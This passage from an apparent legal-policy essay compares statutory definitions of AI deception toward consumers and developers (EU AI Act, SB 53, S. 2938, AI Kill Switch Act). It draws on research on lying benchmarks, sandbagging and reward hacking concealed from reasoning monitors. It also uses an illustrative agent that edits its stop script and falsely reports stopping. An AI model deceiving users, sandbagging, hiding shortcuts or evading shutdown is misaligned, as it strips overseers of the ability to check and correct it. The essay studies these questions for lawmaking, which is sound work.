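Neither law requires a finding about the machine's mind. The mental elements in California's law apply to the person using the bot, which is a problem when the bot departs from its instructions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to widen the law, describes a mock call that *Wired* set up with a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it was easily talked out of them and promised that the patient on the other end "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". An operator who had given the bot those instructions could honestly deny ever intending to mislead anyone.

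The first draft of AB 410 tried to solve this by requiring the bot itself to answer truthfully when asked whether it was human, and to "refrain from attempting to mislead" people about it. A bot cannot pay a fine, and the word "attempting" brings back the question of what the machine is trying to do. The committee's amendments moved the disclosure duties to the person using the bot. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) page shows that a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and there is no sign that it became law before the two-year session ended. Bills with wording close to Maine's failed in Illinois and Massachusetts, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

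"May mislead" is a broad standard. A hotel's automatic text message, "Your room is ready, see you soon!", may give a reasonable guest the impression that a receptionist typed it. This overbreadth does little harm because the hotel can comply by adding one line of disclosure. A ban on all misleading statements would be harder to comply with if it used the same standard, because no single line can make everything else a chatbot says accurate.

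The second pair of laws comes from financial markets. In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell ten contracts at a good price first places orders to buy five hundred. Other traders see the demand and the price rises. He then sells his ten and cancels the orders for five hundred. The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whether or not the trader intended this. The regulation lists signs of manipulation for authorities to consider, such as orders that change the best available price and are cancelled before anyone can trade on them. Under the article's main clause, a trader can defend himself by showing that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

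Suppose a firm trains a trading model on profit alone, and it learns to place large orders and then cancel them. American prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent, at least until somebody at the firm noticed the pattern and let it continue. A European authority would need only the record of orders. Ashton's objection that a spoofing ban without an intent requirement would catch ordinary cancellations still has some force. European law addresses it by requiring a misleading signal as well as a cancellation, and then letting traders explain themselves, but this means innocent traders may have to justify their orders.

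The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer deception across most industries, has used a third definition since 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices or actions regarding a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was misled. When a seller targets a particular group, such as people with a serious illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

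The materiality requirement excludes some false statements that other laws exclude by requiring intent. If Katie tells a customer that the shop opened in 1987 when it opened in 1988, hardly anyone would choose a different mattress on learning the true date, so the FTC can leave the statement alone without deciding whether it was a lie.

### "Purposefully" and "effect" in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the nearest thing in force to a general ban on AI systems that deceive the public. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that violates it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that influences people subliminally or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if the techniques distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably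 likely to cause, significant harm.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* largely remove the mental element that "purposefully" seems to imply. The guidelines attach the word to "manipulative" and treat deceptive techniques as a separate alternative. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Neither the company nor the system has to intend harm.

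The Commission also says that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques from the many examples in its training data. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, because manipulating the raters is one way to get a high rating. The Commission takes the same view of deception, which a system may learn because it improves performance on a task. The companion chatbot that learned to encourage despair could therefore violate the European ban, even though the Texas law could not cover it because nobody intended that behavior.

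The next phrase, "with the objective, or the effect", was a later addition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's original proposal was limited to subliminal techniques and to systems intended to change behaviour. The legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to distortion that is only an effect. On the Commission's reading, the "objective" can belong to the provider, the company using the system, or the system itself. An authority does not have to argue about the system's objective, because the effect is sufficient.

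The effect has to be "materially distorting" people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, which uses the standard of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Likely distortion is enough, and an authority doesn't have to show that a certain percentage of people were fooled. Even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The average consumer is a less useful standard when a system tailors its message to one person, so the Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals then.

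The last requirement is "significant harm", which can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise without rest or water, causing one of them to have a heart attack. The provider may have intended only to promote healthy living. A customer who loses €80 on a non-refundable ticket has probably not suffered significant harm and would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

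The Commission does not require intent, but it does consider something like negligence. A system that "incidentally" gives false information because it hallucinates (makes things up because of a technical flaw) may not count as using deceptive techniques. It is more likely to be exempt if the provider warned users about the problem and built in safeguards, and if the system isn't meant for or used in a sensitive setting such as health or elections. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is also outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harms that were reasonably likely.

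This is a workable compromise, because authorities are used to asking what a company did about a known risk. However, the word "incidental" is unclear. If a chatbot flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training, a regulator would call that a learned technique, while the provider would call it a by-product, and the guidelines support both descriptions. They also recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

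### Two research definitions

Where the guidelines discuss deception that no human intended, the Commission cites two research papers. One defines deception mostly by its effects, and the other by intention and belief.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve "some outcome other than the truth". They chose this wording to avoid having to decide whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals. The word "systematic" excludes accidents. The behaviour must follow a regular pattern that tends to produce false beliefs, and the pattern must make sense as a way of achieving something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

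Their best-known example is CICERO, a program that Meta trained to play the board game *Diplomacy* and to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it played with. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, a technical fault took the program offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

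In a statute, this definition's phrase "some outcome other than the truth" would exclude very little, because nearly every commercial system is optimised for something else, usually sales or user ratings. "Systematic" excludes a good deal more and suits a rule about products. A regulator could compare ten thousand of the airline chatbot's conversations and find that its mistakes about refunds nearly always favour the airline. The word is a poor fit for a single incident, since one lie to one customer is not a pattern. Park and colleagues also intend the definition to cover poker bots such as Pluribus, which bluffs human players into folding, so a legislature would have to exempt games.

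Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever they are talking to, exposes another gap. Park and colleagues count it as deception, and it still appears to be common. *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that all 15 models in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London gave up accurate answers about climate change after users pushed back. But a user who insists on a false claim may have believed it before the conversation began. The model would then have confirmed the belief, not "induced" or "caused" it. A drafter who wants to cover sycophancy also needs a verb like "reinforces".

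A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception as inducing false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes", a definition based on the study of signals between animals. This definition would be worse in a statute, because a court would have to decide what benefits a chatbot.

The second paper that the Commission cites is *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate its definition. One agent, the signaller, deceives another, the target, about a proposition if three conditions hold:

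1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

The mental terms are all defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Intention is defined functionally, as in the previous section, by what the signaller would do if the target's decision were guaranteed.

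Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, and its enemy doesn't. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, and sees whether the army defends its position or retreats before deciding. A strong army prefers to defend and a weak one to retreat, which is worth 1 point, but avoiding an attack is worth 2. A weak army's scores are therefore:

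| | Enemy attacks | Enemy does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak army retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Weak army defends | 0 | 2 |

The enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 1 if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends. All three conditions hold. First, the army defends in order to prevent the attack, because if the enemy were certain not to attack, the army would retreat and collect 3. Second, the enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, because it holds back just as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. Third, the army defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength, and on this definition it therefore doesn't believe that it is strong.

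That third condition is the most useful part for a drafter. It requires only that the signaller lack a belief that the proposition is true, even if it doesn't believe the proposition is false. The AI bookkeeper that made up forty entries to balance the accounts may have had no view about whether those payments took place. A lawyer defending its operator against a charge of "knowingly" false statements could therefore argue that the bookkeeper didn't know the entries were false. The wording "without believing it to be true" closes that loophole, and English law has long treated human fraudsters this way.

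The second condition is the least useful, because it requires the deception to succeed. A customer who distrusts the airline's chatbot and checks the fare rules has no false belief, so under this condition the chatbot hasn't deceived her. The definition is also hard to apply outside a toy example. Sahbane and colleagues used it to screen out deceptive policies in two small games, where their program could check every possible situation, and they warn that such checks might become infeasible for larger problems.

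They also tried preventing deception by training the signaller as if it had no influence over the target. In the war game, this produced honest behaviour. In their other game, the signaller could score only by passing information to the target, and it learned nothing useful. A law against influencing what users believe would have much the same drawback, because teaching also influences what people believe.

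### How much the cause matters

It is often unclear whether a false statement is a strategy or a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses animals to explain the difference. A stick insect misleads birds merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have a theory about what its owner believes, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. One test is whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, which would suggest a reflex.

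Smith and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, want to detect strategic deception because a system that deceives strategically might also try to defeat the usual tests. They do not think every misleading system requires this kind of detection. Sycophancy can harm vulnerable users, but developers can measure it from behaviour and train against it without settling whether it is "really" deception. This is a strong argument for defining deception of the public by its effect. The airline's customer loses the same money whether or not the chatbot misled them strategically, and the airline can correct the chatbot in the same way.

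### Measuring the gap between statement and belief

A legislature that still prefers "knowingly" would need a way to show that a model said one thing and believed another. Researchers have built tests for this. The best known, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, and record what it states. They then ask the question neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise the model is treated as having no belief on the matter. A second AI model determines which version of the proposition each answer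 supports, and a program marks a lie wherever statement and belief differ. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time, which is accurate enough for ranking models but would be weak grounds for a fine.

In early 2025, lie rates among ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate on facts but, if anything, less honest. Some later models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results from 2026, gives honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the model it covers and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These scores may not be strictly comparable, since testers can treat evasive answers differently.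 The original scoring doesn't count an evasion as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

In MASK, Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Their test checks only whether the statement differs from the belief. They wrote the scenarios so that the answer could plausibly mislead somebody, and assumed the intent.

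Smith and colleagues describe a MASK scenario in which the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, where there has been an incident that nobody else knows about. The President arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would count that as a lie, but the reply reads more as if the model took the prompt as a request for a scene from a thriller. Smith and colleagues also asked models whether they would expect such instructions in real use, and most found them much less plausible than instructions from real customers.

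A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. If so, its statement that it was Qwen was false but sincere, and whoever wrote the prompt was responsible for it.

The way a model is questioned can greatly change how honest it appears. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.3 out of 100 for honesty under ordinary questioning. A different prompting method raised the score to 82.6 and cut the share of answers containing lies from 37.6% to 5.6%. The model evidently contained the facts that its earlier answers had denied, but expert witnesses could argue at length over whether it "knew" them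 when it gave those answers.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, sets a more modest target, the "knowing falsehood". The term covers any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive, but excludes misleading truths. This definition still requires a criterion for belief, and the paper lists several alternatives. Under one of them, a model believes a fact if it predicts a body of training text well and could not have done so without absorbing that fact. A regulator could rarely establish this about a model that someone else had trained.

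A good honesty score also does not show that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a game in which an imposter has to fool the other players, and found no significant link between the models' MASK scores and how often they won as the imposter. The sample is small, and bluffing through a long game is very different from answering one question, so a link may still exist.

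All these difficulties come from the word "belief". Comparing what a model says with a log of what it did avoids them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. If a log shows that a model looked up the answer, and the model tells its user that it solved the task unaided, anyone can see that the two accounts conflict.

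### Seven cases and four wordings

This suggests a fourth wording, "asserts what its own records contradict", in addition to "knowingly misleads", "causes a false belief" and a version of the FTC's test. The example of the airline's chatbot can illustrate each of the usual difficulties.

- *Honest error.* It misreads the fare table and says that a non-refundable ticket is refundable.
- *Fiction.* It writes a bedtime story in which every ticket is refundable.
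- *Requested role.* A user who is practising her Spanish asks it to play a clerk who insists that her flight is cancelled.
- *Simplification.* It tells a child that planes stay up because air pushes on the wings from below.
- *True but misleading.* It says that no passenger has ever complained about the refund terms of a fare that went on sale this morning.
- *Silence.* A user writes "I'll take that one, since I may have to cancel", and it books the non-refundable ticket without comment.
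- *Sceptical user.* It invents a refund policy to close a sale, and the user doesn't believe a word of it.

The table shows whether each wording covers each case.

| Case | Knowingly misleads | Causes a false belief | Likely to mislead a reasonable person on a material point | Asserts what its own records contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the fare table counts as a record |
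| Fiction | No | No | No | No, if a story asserts nothing |
| Requested role | Probably not | No | No | Yes, read literally |
| Simplification | Arguably | Yes | No | Possibly |
| True but misleading | Yes, if it knew the fare was new | Yes | Yes | No |
| Silence | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if omissions count | No |
| Sceptical user | Unclear, as nobody was misled | No | Yes | Yes |

Whenever "knowingly misleads" gives an answer, the answer is sensible, but it is hard to prove, since each "yes" in that column depends on a finding about what the chatbot knew. "Causes a false belief" needs no such finding, but it wrongly covers the child's lesson about wings and misses an invented refund policy whenever the customer doesn't believe it. The operator's liability therefore depends on whom the chatbot is talking to.

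The comparison with records makes deception easiest to prove but has the largest loopholes. It does not cover misleading truths or silence, and because a system that keeps poor records has little to contradict, a company could reduce its exposure by logging less.

The reasonable-person wording sorts six of the seven cases correctly. The exception is the honest error, which it treats like the invented policy. That is the right result when a customer wants her money back. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not have to consider what the chatbot knew. But it would be harsh to fine a careful operator for an occasional slip as if it were a sales technique, so the wording needs a defence of reasonable care.

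### A draft clause

A civil rule could combine the third wording with that defence, and use the system's records as evidence:

1. A company must not offer the public an AI system that makes statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable person, among the people it deals with, on a point likely to affect their decisions.
2. A statement or omission can be misleading even if it is literally true, nobody intended it to mislead and nobody believed it.
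3. The company is not liable to a fine if it took reasonable care to prevent statements or omissions of that kind, and corrected the problem promptly after learning of it.
4. If the system's logs contradict what it told a user about its own actions, the company must prove that it took such care.
5. Fiction, games and role-play are exempt while everyone the system is dealing with knows what they are.

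The first paragraph covers the misread fare, and a careful airline could rely on the third. If the chatbot tells a passenger "I've cancelled your hotel" and the log shows no cancellation, the fourth paragraph requires the airline to explain. The last paragraph protects the Spanish lesson, but not a bot that a user sets up to phone her grandmother posing as a bank manager. The legislature would also need to impose a duty to keep logs, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, to discourage sparse record-keeping.

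The clause requires no finding about the machine's mind, but it misses a good deal. Most of the false climate claims in the UNESCO study would probably fall outside it, because somebody who ends a conversation with a wrong idea about the climate may never make a decision based on it. Extending the clause to opinions would cover those claims, but a regulator would then have to police political conversation. A lonely user may also believe a message that no reasonable person would, and if a system wrote that message for him alone, the other people it deals with are a poor standard for judging it. The European approach of examining specific individuals would help him, though it makes liability harder to predict.

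Software is starting to shop on people's behalf, and a false refund policy that fools a customer's AI agent has not misled any "person" until the customer looks at the booking. The legislature could fix this by treating deception of an agent as deception of its owner. The clause also doesn't cover a chatbot that gives an engineer at the company that built it a false answer about whether it followed her test instructions, because she is not a member of the public and no customer has lost anything yet.

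## How have lawmakers defined an AI system deceiving its own developer?

When an engineer gets a false answer from her own company's model, she loses some of her ability to check what the model is doing, and most other safeguards depend on that check. Consumer law is of little use to her because the loss isn't financial.

In May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, mentioned evidence of "deceptive and self-preserving behaviors" in models, but described the risks of the most advanced models as speculative and remote for the moment. Four months later, SB 53 made some deception of developers reportable. Three bills in Congress contain their own versions of this provision.

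Scientists had already tried to define this kind of deception. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued a list of red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the others, which concern self-replication, power-seeking, weapons and cyberattacks.

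| Text | Whom or what the system deceives | About what | Words that suggest a purpose | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Its developer | Anything that helps to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | "to subvert" | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Its developer | The same | "to subvert" | The same |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Human designers or operators | Anything, including its capabilities and objectives | "to deceive", "attempting" | None |
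| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A monitoring or shutdown mechanism | A capability, intention or action | "concealment", "intention" | None |
| IDAIS-Beijing (statement) | Designers or regulators | Its likelihood or capability of crossing a red line | None | "consistently" |

### "Deceptive techniques" and "to subvert"

Under California's SB 53, developers must report any of their models that "uses deceptive techniques" against them "to subvert" their controls or monitoring. The chapter that CounselStack reproduces defines twelve terms, but not "deceptive techniques". The EU AI Act also uses that phrase, and the Commission has issued guidelines on it. A Californian developer must decide without such guidance whether any false statement counts as a technique, or only something more like a method.

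*More on SB 53*, an essay critical of the law, lists "deceptive techniques" among the law's vague standards and argues that such standards make certain safety staff harder to lay off. SB 53 protects these staff from retaliation when they report problems, and they can get a quick court order by showing "reasonable cause", which the essay says is easy when standards are vague. The worry is fair, but the employee still needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer broke the Act's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. A single odd sentence from a chatbot would rarely be enough to support that belief.

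The phrase "to subvert" is harder to interpret. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases this part of the law as a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The word "deliberately" is not in the Act, but it is a natural way to read "uses techniques to subvert". However, English uses the same construction for things that have no plans, as in "a burr uses hooks to cling to a dog's fur".

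Suppose the overnight agent edits its stop script, runs until eight, and writes in its morning report that it stopped at six. The engineer has already checked the log and doesn't believe the report. If "to subvert" refers to a purpose, she has to find out why the agent wrote the false time. If it refers to an effect, she has nothing to report, because her monitoring worked. If it refers to a tendency, meaning that false reports of this kind tend to defeat monitoring whether or not this one did, she can report the incident that morning.

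The tendency reading is the best of these, and another part of SB 53 supports it. The Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists that exception among the amendments made in response to the bill's opponents. The legislature therefore knew how to make a person's state of mind matter, but wrote nothing similar about the model's. A developer could reply that the word "to" is enough to make the model's state of mind matter, and no court has settled the point.

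### Who is left out, and what counts as added risk

SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. For example, a hospital running a frontier model might use its own software to check which patient files the model opens. If the model gave that software a false account, nobody would have to report it to California under this part of the definition. The drafters did consider users, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". They may have thought that consumer law protects customers well enough, or that a developer sees too little of what happens on a customer's computers to report it.

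Still, deception of users is evidence about the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deceptive interactions with users, including one test on coding and another with a broken search tool. A model that tells customers it searched when the tool was broken could well tell its developer the same. A regulator who hears only about deception of developers would miss the cases involving users, which come earlier and are more numerous.

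The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

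This condition partly substitutes for the intent requirement in ordinary law, because it excludes trivial lies. The accounting agent that invents forty invoices, for example, endangers nobody's life. But the Act does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. One developer could reason that monitoring is a safeguard against a model evading control, so any successful deception of the monitors materially increases the risk. Another could reason that a lie about a stop script is too remote from 50 deaths to do so. Large developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish, so a company whose model falls below its own threshold could readily argue that it need not report the deception.

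Deception is the only one of SB 53's four kinds of incident that a developer must report even if no one is hurt. Late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers were right to treat deception differently, since a developer who learns of it only after a disaster is too late to prevent the harm.

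A more basic problem is that the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the better a model is at deceiving its developer, the fewer incidents will be reported. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An inspector might find a deception that the company had missed, which a whistleblower could not report because nobody inside would know about it.

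Two other requirements in SB 53 partly fill the gap. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Neither requirement depends on anyone detecting deception by the model, and the quoted phrase covers circumvention by deception or by other means.

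The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies SB 53's deception wording almost exactly, including the undefined term "deceptive techniques" and the condition that the deception increase catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, however, it doesn't require an injury for loss of control, which makes deception one of the harder incidents to establish. A developer unsure whether a lie increased catastrophic risk might have to report the same event as loss of control.

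### Proving a "true objective"

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators". If the hospital counts as an operator, this definition covers it, whereas SB 53 doesn't. The definition includes "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" and "attempting to subvert" oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A separate definition of "adverse AI incident" adds attempts at scheming, so the bill covers an attempt to attempt to subvert oversight. This wording is harmless in a research agenda but would be awkward in a criminal trial.

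Experiments can at least reveal a model's true capabilities. If a model fails a chemistry test on Monday and passes it on Tuesday, with the same weights and no new reference material, it was capable of passing on Monday. But it wasn't necessarily hiding that capability, because Tuesday's instructions may have been clearer.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*; "sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models by questioning all five, examining their internal activity or training them further, but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too.

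The result points to a difficulty in applying S. 2938. The researchers knew whether the model was hiding a capability only because they had built the deception themselves. An official without that knowledge might retrain a model, see its score rise, and wrongly conclude that it had been hiding a capability that the retraining had taught it. Ordinary test results are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on one group of biology tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says he worries about sandbagging there, though mostly because he worries about it in general. The small drop could equally be due to chance. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance, so developers are already looking for the behaviour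 without a statutory definition.

Objectives are much harder to identify. The CoinRun program's weights contained no statement that its objective was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. The functional test of intent covers only one outcome on one occasion, whereas "true objectives" suggests a settled aim that underlies the system's behaviour in general and differs from the aim it presents. A language model may pursue different aims under different instructions, in which case it may have no single true objective.

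A drafter could keep most of the phrase's value by replacing it with observable conduct, such as "acts to bring about an outcome after denying, when asked, that it would do so". For example, an engineer asks the agent at five whether it will stop at six, and it says yes but edits the script at half past five. She can establish the answer and the edit from the logs, and rerun the agent to see whether avoiding the stop was a reason for the edit. This wording misses an aim that nobody thinks to ask about, but the bill's version would help little there either, since no one would know what to prove.

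### Lying to an engineer

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, one kind of reportable incident is a system's concealment of its own "capability, intention, or action" from "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism". The concealment does not have to cause harm or add risk. A company that finds a hidden action can report it without proving an intention, because the definition lists them as alternatives. The word "intention" matters only when a system hides a plan and never carries it out, and the evidence would then normally be a plan in its written reasoning. Replacing "intention" with "a plan recorded in its outputs or reasoning" would cover that case without requiring a judgment about whether AI systems have intentions.

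The bill is much less clear about lies to people. When the agent tells the engineer that it stopped at six, the log still shows it running until eight. If the log is the monitoring mechanism, the agent has lied to the engineer but concealed nothing from the mechanism. She could argue that her company monitors its agents by having her read the morning reports, which makes her part of the mechanism. The drafting gives her some support. The bill requires companies to maintain a "technical capability" to shut systems down but doesn't use "technical" before "mechanism", which may mean that a mechanism can include people. But most people wouldn't call an engineer a mechanism, and a company that guesses wrongly and files no report could owe up to $2 million a day. Adding "or from a person responsible for overseeing it" would remove the doubt.

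The wording also covers some obedient behaviour. If a hospital tells its assistant to keep certain actions on patients' files out of the general logs for privacy, and the assistant complies, it conceals actions from a monitoring mechanism, so the clause needs the words "without authorisation". The wording does not cover a manager who switches off the logging to avoid bad news, because the concealment must be "by such technology".

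### Is omission concealment?

In the examples so far, the system says something false. Two findings from autumn 2026 concern systems that left something out.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that departs from what developers and users want. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI classes this kind of behaviour as deception.

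Lawyers would hesitate to call a model's silence deception, because American courts generally treat silence as fraud only if the silent person had a duty to speak. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had left out some facts when he asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist, because no clear rule had required him to volunteer them. By analogy, a model that can't find one of three spreadsheets and builds a sales report from the other two has concealed the problem only if something required the model to mention it.

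A developer can give a model that duty with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Report anything that stopped you from completing part of the task." The Codex result suggests that such instructions also reduce the behaviour, so a law that relied on them would encourage a useful practice. A statute could define a "known obstacle" as merely one that the model received information about. A log showing that the computer returned "file not found" during the task would meet that definition.

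None of the current texts clearly covers a model that writes a sales report without disclosing that it couldn't find a spreadsheet. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude this case because a sales report is unrelated to controls or catastrophe, and usually also because the person misled is a customer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, failing to find a file does not seem to be a "capability, intention, or action", and the model hid the failure from a reader, not from a monitoring mechanism. S. 2938 might cover the case if leaving out the problem counts as behaviour "to deceive".

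The other finding comes from a Google training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a good mark without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's fuller report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused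 the decline.

The percentages understate the change. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving slightly, even though it was taking more shortcuts overall.

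Under a definition based on effect, this was arguably deception, because anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have learned less. A purpose is much harder to show. The comparison explains why training made the model mention shortcuts less, but it doesn't establish that the trained model leaves them out in order to mislead anyone. To apply the functional test, Google would have to check whether the finished model mentions shortcuts more often when it has reason to expect no penalty.

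SB 53 would probably still not have required a report. A small experimental run doesn't obviously increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the model may not have been large enough to count as a frontier model, although SB 53 counts the computing power used in later training as well as in the original run. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require an increase in risk, and an unmentioned shortcut is an "action". But anyone who examined the solution could have seen the shortcut, so a company could deny that the model had concealed it.

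If a law required developers to report when a model writes about cheating in its reasoning, they would have a motive to train the model not to write about it. Google's run indicates what that training might produce. Drafters should therefore treat written reasoning as evidence about a model's behaviour, and should not attach the penalty to what the reasoning contains.

### A wording based on logs

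A developer usually has better records of its own systems than an airline has of its chatbot. A reporting rule for deception of developers can therefore rest on the mismatch between a system's report and its logged actions, which was only one piece of evidence in the consumer rule:

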